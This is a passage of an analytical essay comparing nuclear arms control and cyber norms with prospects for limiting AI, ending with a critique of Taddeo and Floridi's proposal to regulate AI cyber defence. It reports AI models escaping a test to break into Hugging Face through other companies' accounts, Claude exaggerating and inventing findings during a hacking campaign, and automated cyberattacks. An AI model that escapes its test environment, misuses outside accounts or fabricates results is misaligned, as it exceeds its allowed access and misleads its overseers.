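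On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may be a sign of movement. Daryl Kimball is less hopeful because the five recognised nuclear powers have held a dialogue of this kind since 2010 without tangible results, as he notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

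### Whether arms control works only where nobody needs it

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states, because the hostility that makes them want weapons also prevents them from giving up any that matter. He thought they could agree once relations improved, but would then have little need to. Gray liked to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) quotes the quip in its foreword and extends his argument to a century of treaties.

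Dodge points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its number of long-range warheads after the 1972 agreements, although American negotiators had expected limits on missile defence to slow the build-up. When the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty in 2002, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty reducing their offensive forces, although many people had predicted a new race. Both examples count against the belief that limiting defences automatically restrains missiles. The second is less clear over a longer period, because Perkovich thinks China is now expanding its missile force partly so that it could survive an American attack. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defence could fuel a further build-up.

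Perkovich answers Gray's objection by arguing that pursuing restraint can itself improve relations, which then makes further restraint easier. This is hard to prove, since nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the treaties. A simpler reply is that hostile states have repeatedly reached agreements. Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that states often negotiate to gain an advantage, and that successful treaties have served several purposes at once.

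Compliance has also been better than Gray's argument suggests, though far from perfect. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, then corrected the violation. Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. But the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the United States judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits even after inspections stopped. The United States has itself repeatedly withdrawn from agreements, and it left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying.

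Gray's argument explains deep cuts better than it explains caps. Ronald Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, but the Soviet Union accepted only six years later, under Gorbachev. The biggest reductions came after the rivalry ended. While it lasted, the superpowers still capped their launchers, restricted missile defences and stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If AI follows the nuclear pattern, continuing hostility between the United States and China would make it very hard for either to give up advanced AI, but they could still agree to a limit that left both with a great deal of it.

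A treaty that limits some weapons can still lead to more spending on others, because military leaders and senators have often demanded money for other weapons in return for their support. During the SALT talks, Senator Stuart Symington complained that the administration was using them to push Congress into "heavy additional arms expenditures".

### Why AI is harder to limit

Nuclear treaties limited objects that inspectors or satellites could count. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and once a developer publishes it, no government can recall every copy. Specialised chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points to large-scale smuggling of advanced chips and to better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. A limit on chips would therefore restrict AI less each year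 unless governments kept tightening it. Chips also give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

AI has wider uses than nuclear technology, so restricting it means giving up more. The SS-20 missile was useful only for war, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A country that gave up the bomb could still have a modern economy, whereas strict limits on frontier AI might hold back medicine, science and industry. Governments would probably have to restrict particular capabilities or very large training runs, and would then argue about where to set the limits.

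Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's warning that such companies may undervalue national interests. A government would have to make its own firms obey a limit before it could promise a rival to observe it. States already license private operators of nuclear power stations, so this obstacle is smaller than it might seem.

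The pace of change may be a bigger problem. More than five years passed between Johnson's letter and the treaties of 1972. Open AI models often catch up with the best ones within months, so a threshold negotiators chose at the start of talks that long could be irrelevant by the end. SALT I had this problem even though weapons technology changed more slowly, since putting several warheads on one missile made a limit on launchers much less useful. An AI agreement would need a way to revise its limits without a new treaty each time.

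AI also has no obvious equivalent of secure retaliation. Once a country could destroy its rival after any attack, more warheads added little to deterrence. There may be no comparable point at which a country has enough AI. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI rises continuously with performance, while even an old and simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. A state that stopped improving its AI would keep losing ground to one that continued. The article allows that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but that would make coming second even worse. Some strategists hope to create a substitute for retaliation by threatening to sabotage the AI projects of any country that gets too far ahead.

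Parity may not help as much with AI as it did with nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers became easier to restrain when they drew level because a small lead no longer mattered. In the model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, a small gain in speed can decide the race, so close competitors take the greatest risks.

### Why AI may be easier to limit

The most advanced AI still depends on equipment from very few companies. Nvidia dominates the design of the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that nuclear-style rules may suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier AI meets the last two conditions for now. Chinese manufacturers may eventually make comparable chips, which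 could make such rules less effective.

The United States and China also start from a safer position than the Soviet Union did in 1946. Both can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, which limits what either could gain by coming first in AI. This protection would disappear if AI could find missile submarines or disable the systems that launch a counterattack. A promise not to use AI for those purposes might therefore do as much for stability as a limit on the models.

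The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI might harm the country that built it. A stored warhead stays where its owner put it, barring an accident. A state that lost control of a superintelligence could suffer as much as its rival. If both governments feared this enough, they would be in a trust game, and cheating would be less tempting than it was with missiles, even if they agreed on little else. But Hatz finds that many researchers see no consensus on the dangers of AI comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima.

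Fallout from nuclear tests is the closest precedent for a loss of control over AI, because it harmed the countries doing the testing as well as everyone else. By 1963 scientists had found radioactive strontium from the tests in American children's teeth. The superpowers agreed to stop the tests that spread the most fallout, though they went on developing new warheads through underground tests. A similar AI agreement might ban only the training methods that both governments considered most likely to cause a loss of control, while the rest of the competition continued.

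## What two decades of cyber conflict and cyber rules show

Unlike nuclear missiles, cyber weapons are software that a government can hide on an ordinary computer, and no treaty limits them. Governments have agreed on voluntary rules of behaviour instead. No cyberattack has yet started a war between major powers, but the rules probably had little to do with that.

### How cyber weapons differ from nuclear ones

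Revealing a cyber weapon can make it useless, whereas testing a missile makes a threat more convincing. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, explain that a rival who learns of a cyber weapon can fix the flaw it exploits. Governments therefore hide their tools and could safely declare little to an inspector. A state that finds an intruder in its networks may also be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, because both need the same access.

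Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, but neither has officially confirmed it. After researchers published how the worm worked, software makers fixed the security flaws it had used.

Old cyberweapons can stay useful if people are slow to patch their systems. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. It used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to exploit a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The following month Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through a Ukrainian tax program. It spread far beyond Ukraine, crippled the shipping company Maersk, and cost an estimated $10 billion worldwide.

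Attribution, or working out who is responsible for a cyberattack, took months in both cases. The United States formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, but did not respond to either attack with military force. Most cyber operations stay below the threshold of war, so states use them all the time, whereas no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

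### Constant engagement

The United States used to respond to cyberattacks mainly with diplomacy, prosecutions and sanctions. In 2018 its Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement", and the Pentagon adopted a matching strategy of "defending forward". American operators would work continuously inside foreign networks to disrupt attacks at their source, rather than wait for an attack and threaten to punish it. Michael Fischerkeller, who helped develop the doctrine, argues that rivals in cyberspace constantly exploit each other's weaknesses but tacitly stop short of anything equivalent to armed force.

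The United States soon put the new approach into practice. In June 2019 it responded to Iran's downing of a drone with a limited cyber operation instead of an airstrike. The same month, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), the United States revealed that it had planted malware in Russia's electricity grid as a deterrent.

Constant engagement can worsen the security dilemma because an operator who enters a network to stop attacks looks much like one preparing an attack. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* recommended limited operations and better protection of American systems instead.

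The doctrine also rests on the belief that threats do little to prevent cyberattacks, which Booth and Reddie tested in a war game called Tantalus. Players chose an action, saw any threats that others had made against it, and could then change their minds. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a conventional one. But players seldom made threats against cyberattacks, perhaps because they thought such attacks inevitable. Threatening a cyberattack in return worked less well than threatening a nuclear one. The result suggests that governments gave up on deterrence too early, though players risk much less than officials do by backing down or standing firm.

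### Evidence on escalation

Cyber incidents between rival states have mostly been mild. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a dataset of 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. (The version published in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) has 429.) Of the 433, 61 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent were simple disruption, and about 11 per cent did more serious damage to systems. On a severity scale from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass deaths, no incident scored above 6.

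The attacks also rarely worked as coercion. Only about 12 incidents, or 2.8 per cent, led the target to make a concession. An earlier version of the dataset had 266 incidents and a rate of 4.5 per cent, which is also about 12 concessions, so the 167 incidents added since then led to hardly any.

The public also seems reluctant to escalate. For the Atlantic Council study, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether the available responses included cyber operations. Escalation was chosen by 9.9 per cent of Americans, 15.8 per cent of Russians and 5.5 per cent of Israelis. Among Americans who preferred a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they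 had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations offer states a way out of a crisis. Both also worked on the dataset and wrote the Cato paper, so the three sources are not independent.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for Good Authority, report a similar reluctance in their experiment with almost 1,100 Americans. In scenarios where an attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory airstrikes was 42 per cent if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. Even 42 per cent is a lot of support for bombing another country. Kreps and Das find in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that American casualties sharply increase support for airstrikes after a cyberattack. The public reaction so far may have been mild largely because cyberattacks have killed so few people.

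Officials have been cautious because they think cyberattacks are very dangerous, whereas the public has been slow to retaliate because it thinks them less serious than bombs. In war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, reports that in five of the six games they launched cyberattacks only after conventional attacks. Many feared that going first with a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war". Both attitudes make war less likely, but officials' fear may weaken as governments get used to attacking each other's networks.

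*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the most worrying results, from a game in which 580 players in 115 teams faced two crises with a nuclear-armed neighbour, one more severe than the other. Some teams learned that they could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system by hacking it, some that the neighbour could do the same to theirs, some both and some neither.

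| What the team knew | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side could hack the other | 28% | 0% |
| Only the neighbour could hack | 28% | 0% |
| Both could hack | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team could hack | 41% | 21% |

Teams that were vulnerable to hacking mostly became more careful, although the researchers had expected fear of being hacked might cause teams to strike first. The teams that used nuclear weapons all had a cyber weapon of their own. Schneider and colleagues attribute the nuclear use to overconfidence. Having the cyber weapon encouraged teams to try to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, even though nobody had told them how long it would work.

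### Why escalation has been rare

Researchers broadly agree that cyberattacks have seldom led to physical force, but they disagree about the reason, and each explanation gives a different forecast.

One explanation for restraint in cyber conflict is that secrecy helps prevent escalation. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Lonergan, 2023) argues that because cyber operations are hidden and deniable, leaders have time and room to respond quietly or not at all. The main exception it gives is an attack on nuclear command systems. If this is right, restraint should last as long as attacks remain deniable and do limited damage.

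Another explanation is that cyber operations have looked safer than they are because relations between the major powers were fairly calm. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), which Jervis wrote with Jason Healey, that calm has allowed cyber operations to work as a pressure valve since 1991 by giving leaders a non-lethal way to act. In a tense period, the same operations could set off a conflict, and the change might come quickly.

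Fischerkeller adds that nobody has seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. Even though he supports constant engagement in ordinary competition, he does not expect its unspoken limits to survive a crisis. He distinguishes two dangers. In inadvertent escalation, a state does something it thinks is harmless and its rival takes it as a serious attack. In accidental escalation, an attack does more than its planners intended, as when malware meant for a local power network brings down a wider one. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) accepts that studies find little link between cyberattacks and escalation, but warns that the United States or China might mistake the other's spying for preparations to attack, and strike first.

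The record doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because almost all of it comes from conditions in which they predict the same outcome. It is good evidence that spying and minor sabotage in peacetime don't cause wars, but it provides very little evidence about a crisis over Taiwan.

### Attacks at machine speed

AI changes several conditions that may have kept escalation rare. In 2025 and 2026, attackers began using AI for much of the work of an intrusion. Taddeo and Floridi had called for rules on such systems years earlier.

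The first risk of automating cyber defence is that governments would have less time to decide how to respond. They took seven or eight months to formally blame another state for WannaCry or NotPetya, and by then the immediate anger had faded. A defensive system that could trace an attack and hit back within seconds would remove that delay, and might retaliate before anyone had checked that it had identified the right culprit. An article for War on the Rocks argues that greater speed and shorter decision times add chance and uncertainty to crises, and so create more ways to start a nuclear war unintentionally.

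AI could also increase the number of attacks. The dataset has 433 incidents, none above level 6. If incidents are independent, that record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of up to 0.7 per cent that any one incident exceeds level 6. At the dataset's rate of incidents, that could mean one such attack every seven years. With ten times as many incidents and the same risk in each, there could be more than one a year.

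Faster cyber operations need not lead to faster political decisions. Leaders still decide whether to launch an airstrike, and AI can help defenders repair weaknesses before anyone uses them. But leaders may hand over some decisions in advance. Many of the vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' game did so, either by letting lower-ranking commanders use nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyberattack disabled its command system. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider suggests that highly centralised command systems, though efficient, can create pressure for deliberate nuclear use because they give a rival a single target whose loss could be disastrous.

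It is unclear how AI systems would behave in a crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They expected escalation, based on earlier studies, but at first the two states avoided war. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows what makes such systems escalate.

The past pattern will probably hold for espionage, even when AI does it, because governments have long tolerated spying. There is much less reason to expect it to hold for automated counterattacks during a military crisis, where the delay and human caution that helped produce the pattern could disappear.

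### The UN talks

The United Nations has discussed cyber security since 1998. Groups of government experts began meeting in 2004 and agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security* (2023). In the 2013 report, the experts accepted that international law, especially the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace.

The 2015 report added 11 voluntary norms, meaning standards of behaviour that do not bind states in law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock* lists four that the United States had promoted for peacetime:

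- States should not interfere with each other's critical infrastructure.
- They should not target the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks.
- They should help other countries to investigate attacks.
- They are responsible for actions that originate from their territory.

In June 2017 the next group failed to agree. In *Explanation of Position*, the American delegate, Markoff (2017), said she had wanted clear statements on how the law of self-defence, the laws of war and the law on countermeasures apply. (Countermeasures are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law.) She accused the states that refused of believing they could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

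Cuba gave the opposite interpretation. In the *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* (2017), its delegate objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations" and that states claiming to be victims could use it to justify sanctions or even military action. Cuba wanted a binding treaty and a forum open to every UN member. *Back to Square One?*, published by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre that works with NATO, reports that Russia and China also opposed the draft.

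The talks collapsed four days before the NotPetya attack. The experts had agreed on about 95 per cent of the text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review*, and some accounts blame Cuba's last-minute refusal. Others think the rival positions could not be reconciled. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) calls the refusal irresponsible, arguing that no international lawyer could deny that these bodies of law apply. But the two sides also had different interests. A right to retaliate is most useful to a country that can identify its attackers and hit back hard, while a weaker country may reasonably fear being falsely accused.

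The General Assembly then set up two parallel groups, one proposed by Washington and another, open to all members, proposed by Moscow. Both reached consensus in 2021. States now agreed that the laws of war apply to cyber operations in armed conflict, a position Cuba had rejected four years earlier. Fischerkeller points out that they still did not agree on how those laws, or the UN Charter, apply.

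On 11 July 2025, after four more years of talks, a UN working group agreed by consensus to create the first permanent UN body on cyber security (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). Its first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The first full session took place in July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account, says that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements. Smaller thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

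### The Obama–Xi pledge

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise. According to a White House fact sheet, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and hold talks on cybercrime twice a year. The pledge did not cover military or political spying. The United States said it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up very little. China had more to give up, but it was also under pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* describes press leaks in the preceding weeks that Washington might impose sanctions on Chinese beneficiaries of cyber theft.

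Chinese hacking did fall. In June 2016, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China. By Lawfare's reading of FireEye's data, these groups were inside 60 to 70 networks a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month from the autumn of 2015.

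But most of the fall came too early for the pledge to have caused it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It points to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which centralised control of cyber operations, to public exposure of Chinese hacking in 2013, and to American indictments and the threat of sanctions. A FireEye analyst told FCW, in *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), that China was "recalculating" how to use cyber espionage rather than giving it up. The figures also cover only intrusions FireEye detected, so some of the decline may reflect better-hidden hacking.

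The improvement did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing business secrets, and American officials said that China had broken its commitments. At best, the pledge seems to have reinforced a decline that had begun more than a year earlier.

### What voluntary norms changed

The norms have changed what governments say. States that once disputed whether international law applied in cyberspace now accept that it does, and a victim can accuse an attacker of breaking a rule that the attacker's government endorsed.

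Changes in what states do are much harder to find. Russia helped write the 2015 norm against interfering with critical infrastructure, and two years later NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks and power companies. The United States promoted the same norm and later put malware in Russia's grid. The norms also can't explain why cyberattacks have stayed mild, because that pattern began before them, in 2000 or earlier.

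The UN process has also produced some confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their capabilities. One is a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that such measures are not arms control. They might still prevent the kind of inadvertent escalation Fischerkeller describes, though it would be very hard to tell when they had prevented a crisis.

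The Obama–Xi pledge probably had more effect than the UN norms, even if the effect was small and brief. It covered one practice that both governments could describe precisely. Private security companies could see some of the violations, and Washington had credibly threatened sanctions. The UN norms have no inspectors or agreed penalties, and their signatories still dispute how a victim may respond.

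## Taddeo and Floridi's case for regulating AI in cyber defence

The UN norms left open how a victim may respond to a cyberattack. In April 2018, ten months after the UN talks collapsed, the University of Oxford philosophers Taddeo and Floridi argued in the Nature article *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race* that AI had made this gap dangerous. They expected many governments to use AI for national cyber defence by the end of the decade. They warned that without agreed limits, automated defences could turn small clashes between states into physical attacks.

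### The argument and the remedy

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI makes cyberattacks, and responses to them, faster, more precise and more disruptive.
2. AI can find and disable the source of an attack without identifying the person or government behind it. States that used to hold back because they were unsure whom to blame can now strike.
3. As states use more aggressive AI defences, their opponents will respond more fiercely, and the cycle might end in a physical attack.
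4. Rules that one state adopts alone will not prevent this.
5. States therefore need an international doctrine that defines which cyber operations are legal, what counts as a proportionate response and how to punish violations.

The second premise describes a benefit as well as a danger. Taddeo and Floridi wrote that AI "makes deterrence possible", because a state could punish attacks that it once had to ignore. They wanted to keep that benefit without setting off the cycle in the third premise, and proposed three steps:

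- **Legal boundaries.** States would agree on red lines, meaning stated thresholds that separate permitted acts from forbidden ones. These would say which targets are off limits. States would also agree on what makes a response proportionate.
- **Tests with allies.** Friendly countries would hold "sparring" matches between their AI systems, and no state would deploy a system that had not been through one. Allies would have to tell each other about fatal weaknesses in key systems and infrastructure.
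- **Monitoring and enforcement.** States would agree on how to audit AI-run cyber defence and correct its mistakes. An authority "with teeth", such as the UN Security Council, would rule on violations, and offenders would face economic or political sanctions.

With the UN deadlocked, Taddeo and Floridi asked NATO and the EU to go first. They criticised the EU for treating cyber defence as a matter of making its own networks tougher. An EU directive already had criteria for identifying critical infrastructure, such as health systems and water supplies, and they suggested using the same criteria to decide what states may not attack.

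### How much faster and more disruptive attacks have become

In 2018 the evidence for the first premise was thin. Taddeo and Floridi cited a commercial product that could isolate suspicious parts of a network, and a 2016 competition run by the Pentagon's research agency in which seven AI systems attacked one another while repairing their own flaws. They opened the article with an estimate that damage from cyberattacks would rise from $5 billion in 2017 to perhaps $6 trillion a year by 2021. The comparison is unreliable because the usual estimate of damage from the NotPetya attack alone is twice the 2017 figure.

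The evidence on speed is now much stronger. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which had deceived Claude by posing as security testers. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a target's systems to breaking in. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

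Ten months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and moved through several of its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI ran from start to finish. The company used AI of its own to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test.

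Nobody had ordered that attack, but in November 2026 Google reported a deliberate one, which its analysts believe was the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage. The hackers' system watched for software updates, worked out what flaw each one fixed and attacked computers through it, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Data on one of the system's servers suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google also found a group linked to China building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

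AI has not clearly made attacks more precise. In the 2025 campaign, Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Google's analysts found that the fully automated tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces.

The evidence on disruption is mixed. The spying campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion took data but did far less damage than WannaCry. But US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, as PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk it is an active threat* reports, and hackers had recently breached water systems. By Google's count, attackers exploited 22 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. CyberScoop reports that Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI cyber official, told an audience in 2026 that attacks still follow the same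 basic steps but now move at "an incredible speed", which fairly summarises how far events have confirmed the first premise.

### Whether striking the source can deter

Taddeo explains the second premise more fully in two other papers from 2018. In *How to Deter in Cyberspace*, Taddeo (2018) argues that the usual theory of deterrence fails online. Deterrence requires a state to know who attacked it, but attackers route their operations through other people's computers. It also requires credible threats, but states hide the attacks they have suffered and seldom reveal what they can do. Finally, it relies on either defence, which always has gaps, or retaliation, which may escalate the conflict.

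Taddeo proposes instead that the victim identify the attacking machines and damage them to demonstrate what it can do. This would not deter the attack already under way, but it is supposed to discourage the same opponent from trying again. In *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace*, Taddeo (2018) adds that a state that retaliates consistently will build a reputation that deters better over time.

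The weakness is that the attacker may lose very little when the source of an attack is destroyed. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker and has a 30 per cent chance of working, so each attempt is worth 30 on average. An attacker using its own equipment, worth 50, would lose more to certain retaliation than it could expect to gain, but one using a hijacked computer would lose perhaps 1 and find another. At Hugging Face the agents worked through many short-lived machines, so there might have been nothing left for a counterattack to damage.

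In *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, David Blagden (2020), a political scientist at the University of Exeter, offers a better answer to the problem of the unknown attacker. He argues that an attack meant to change a state's behaviour reveals the attacker's interests, and that the victim can harm those interests without knowing the attacker's identity. If an unidentified NATO country attacked Russia, for example, Russia could retaliate against something that all NATO countries value. The attacker would suffer a real loss, which it would not if Russia destroyed a borrowed server.

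Blagden's method has its own drawbacks. It helps much less with theft or spying, where the attacker may want nothing from the victim except data. Blagden accepts that it could lead victims to punish innocent states or civilians. A third country might also stage an attack so that the victim would retaliate against that country's enemy. Working out whose interests an attack serves is a political judgement, so a government could not safely leave it to an automatic system.

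AI also weakens one of Blagden's supporting points, that the list of suspects shrinks as the damage grows because few attackers can carry out the most damaging attacks. Google warned in September 2026 that AI was giving poorly resourced attackers the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). An impressive attack is therefore weaker evidence than before that a government was behind it.

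### Innocent machines

Taddeo calls the attacking system "a justifiable target for retaliation". This is the hardest part of the theory to defend, because the system often belongs to someone who has done nothing wrong. If an attacker takes over a hospital's computer in a neutral country and uses it to attack a power company, a counterattack on the source hits the hospital.

The Hugging Face case shows how easily this could happen. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had got into four accounts on other companies' services and used one to relay traffic and another to store data. An automatic counterattack could have damaged a bystander's account while leaving the models untouched. Five days passed between Hugging Face's public disclosure and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible. Retaliation would not have deterred anyone, because the models were trying to find the answers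 to a test and no person had chosen the target.

If the victim had been a Chinese government network, a counterattack could have turned a laboratory accident into an incident between two nuclear powers. Taddeo and Floridi called for a clear chain of responsibility for AI in national defence, but they had in mind systems that a state deployed on purpose.

Even blocking an attacker can affect the wrong target. On 5 December 2026 the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to AI-run attacks on governments and critical infrastructure. It advised organisations to check each address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A strike that deletes data or destroys a system would need far more certainty about the target than a block, which can be lifted the next day.

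The second premise is still partly right. Cutting off an attacking machine, whoever owns it, can interrupt the attack and protect the victim without punishing anyone. A defender can often do this by blocking the machine's traffic or asking the company that hosts it to shut it down.

Taddeo may also have dismissed defence too early. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye lists four ways to prevent cyberattacks: threats of punishment, denial (making attacks fail), entanglement (making them hurt the attacker too) and norms. Taddeo thought deterrence by defence was "guaranteed to be ineffective", since a determined attacker will always find some weakness. But *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the model completed a simulated 32-step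 intrusion but struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders. Newer models may do better, though defences may also improve.

Other specialists disagree about how much any theory of cyber deterrence has achieved. Soesanto, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, thinks that attempts to apply existing deterrence theories to cyberspace have had limited practical success and may have been counterproductive. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, which draws on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, concludes that cyber operations can deter, though uncertain attribution and the number of non-state attackers limit how far older deterrence theory applies.

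### Whether the cycle is an arms race

No AI-run attack made public in 2025 or 2026 is known to have set off the cycle in the third premise. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts and told the authorities. Hugging Face closed the gaps, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to the police. But most governments do not let companies retaliate, so these cases are weak evidence of what two armed forces would do.

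According to Taddeo, the cycle would start when AI systems learn from each exchange and launch a more aggressive counterattack each time. That can happen only if governments have authorised the systems to counterattack. Past cyber conflict has been mild, which gives some reason for doubt, but automation would remove the human delay that may have helped to keep it mild. The third premise is a plausible warning, but nobody has yet been able to test it.

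Taddeo and Floridi call this cycle an arms race, but they describe escalation in the use of cyber weapons, and their remedy also addresses use. It would restrict which targets a state may attack and how forcefully it may retaliate, and it would require tests and audits. It would not limit how many tools a state builds, how many hackers it hires or how much compute it uses for attacks, so a government could follow every rule and still double its cyber budget each year.

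The best reply is that restraint in use might slow the build-up indirectly. Governments hide their cyber tools, so rivals mostly see and react to each other's behaviour. Fewer aggressive operations would then lower the reaction term in Richardson's equations. The proposal does not mention spying, so the effect would be smaller if states are arming in response to that.

Taddeo's theory of deterrence could prolong a cyber arms race. A state that wants to deter by demonstration needs tools that can damage any attacker's machines, and it has to replace the ones it reveals. *Beyond Punishment* (2019) points out that deterrence theory has justified building and keeping arsenals ever since it began. The proposal could make the race less dangerous, but it gives states little reason to end it.

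### What a state can do alone

The fourth premise is too strong. The feared cycle needs two sides, so a state that forbids its own AI to counterattack without human approval removes one of them. It also protects itself from the embarrassment or more serious consequences of attacking a bystander. The FBI offered a modest rule of this kind in December 2026, when it advised organisations to let software carry out basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines, and to have staff review the response afterwards.

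Governments have been slower to restrict themselves. Taddeo and Floridi complained that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not explain when the United States would use them abroad. The directive also exempted cyber systems, and a 2023 revision kept the exemption. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 aims to "disrupt and deter" attackers, and one of its objectives is to use AI to expand operations.

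Taddeo and Floridi are right, however, that one state cannot establish effective red lines alone. A rival has to know where a threshold is to avoid crossing it, and two states that measure proportionality differently will each think the other has overreacted.

### Red lines

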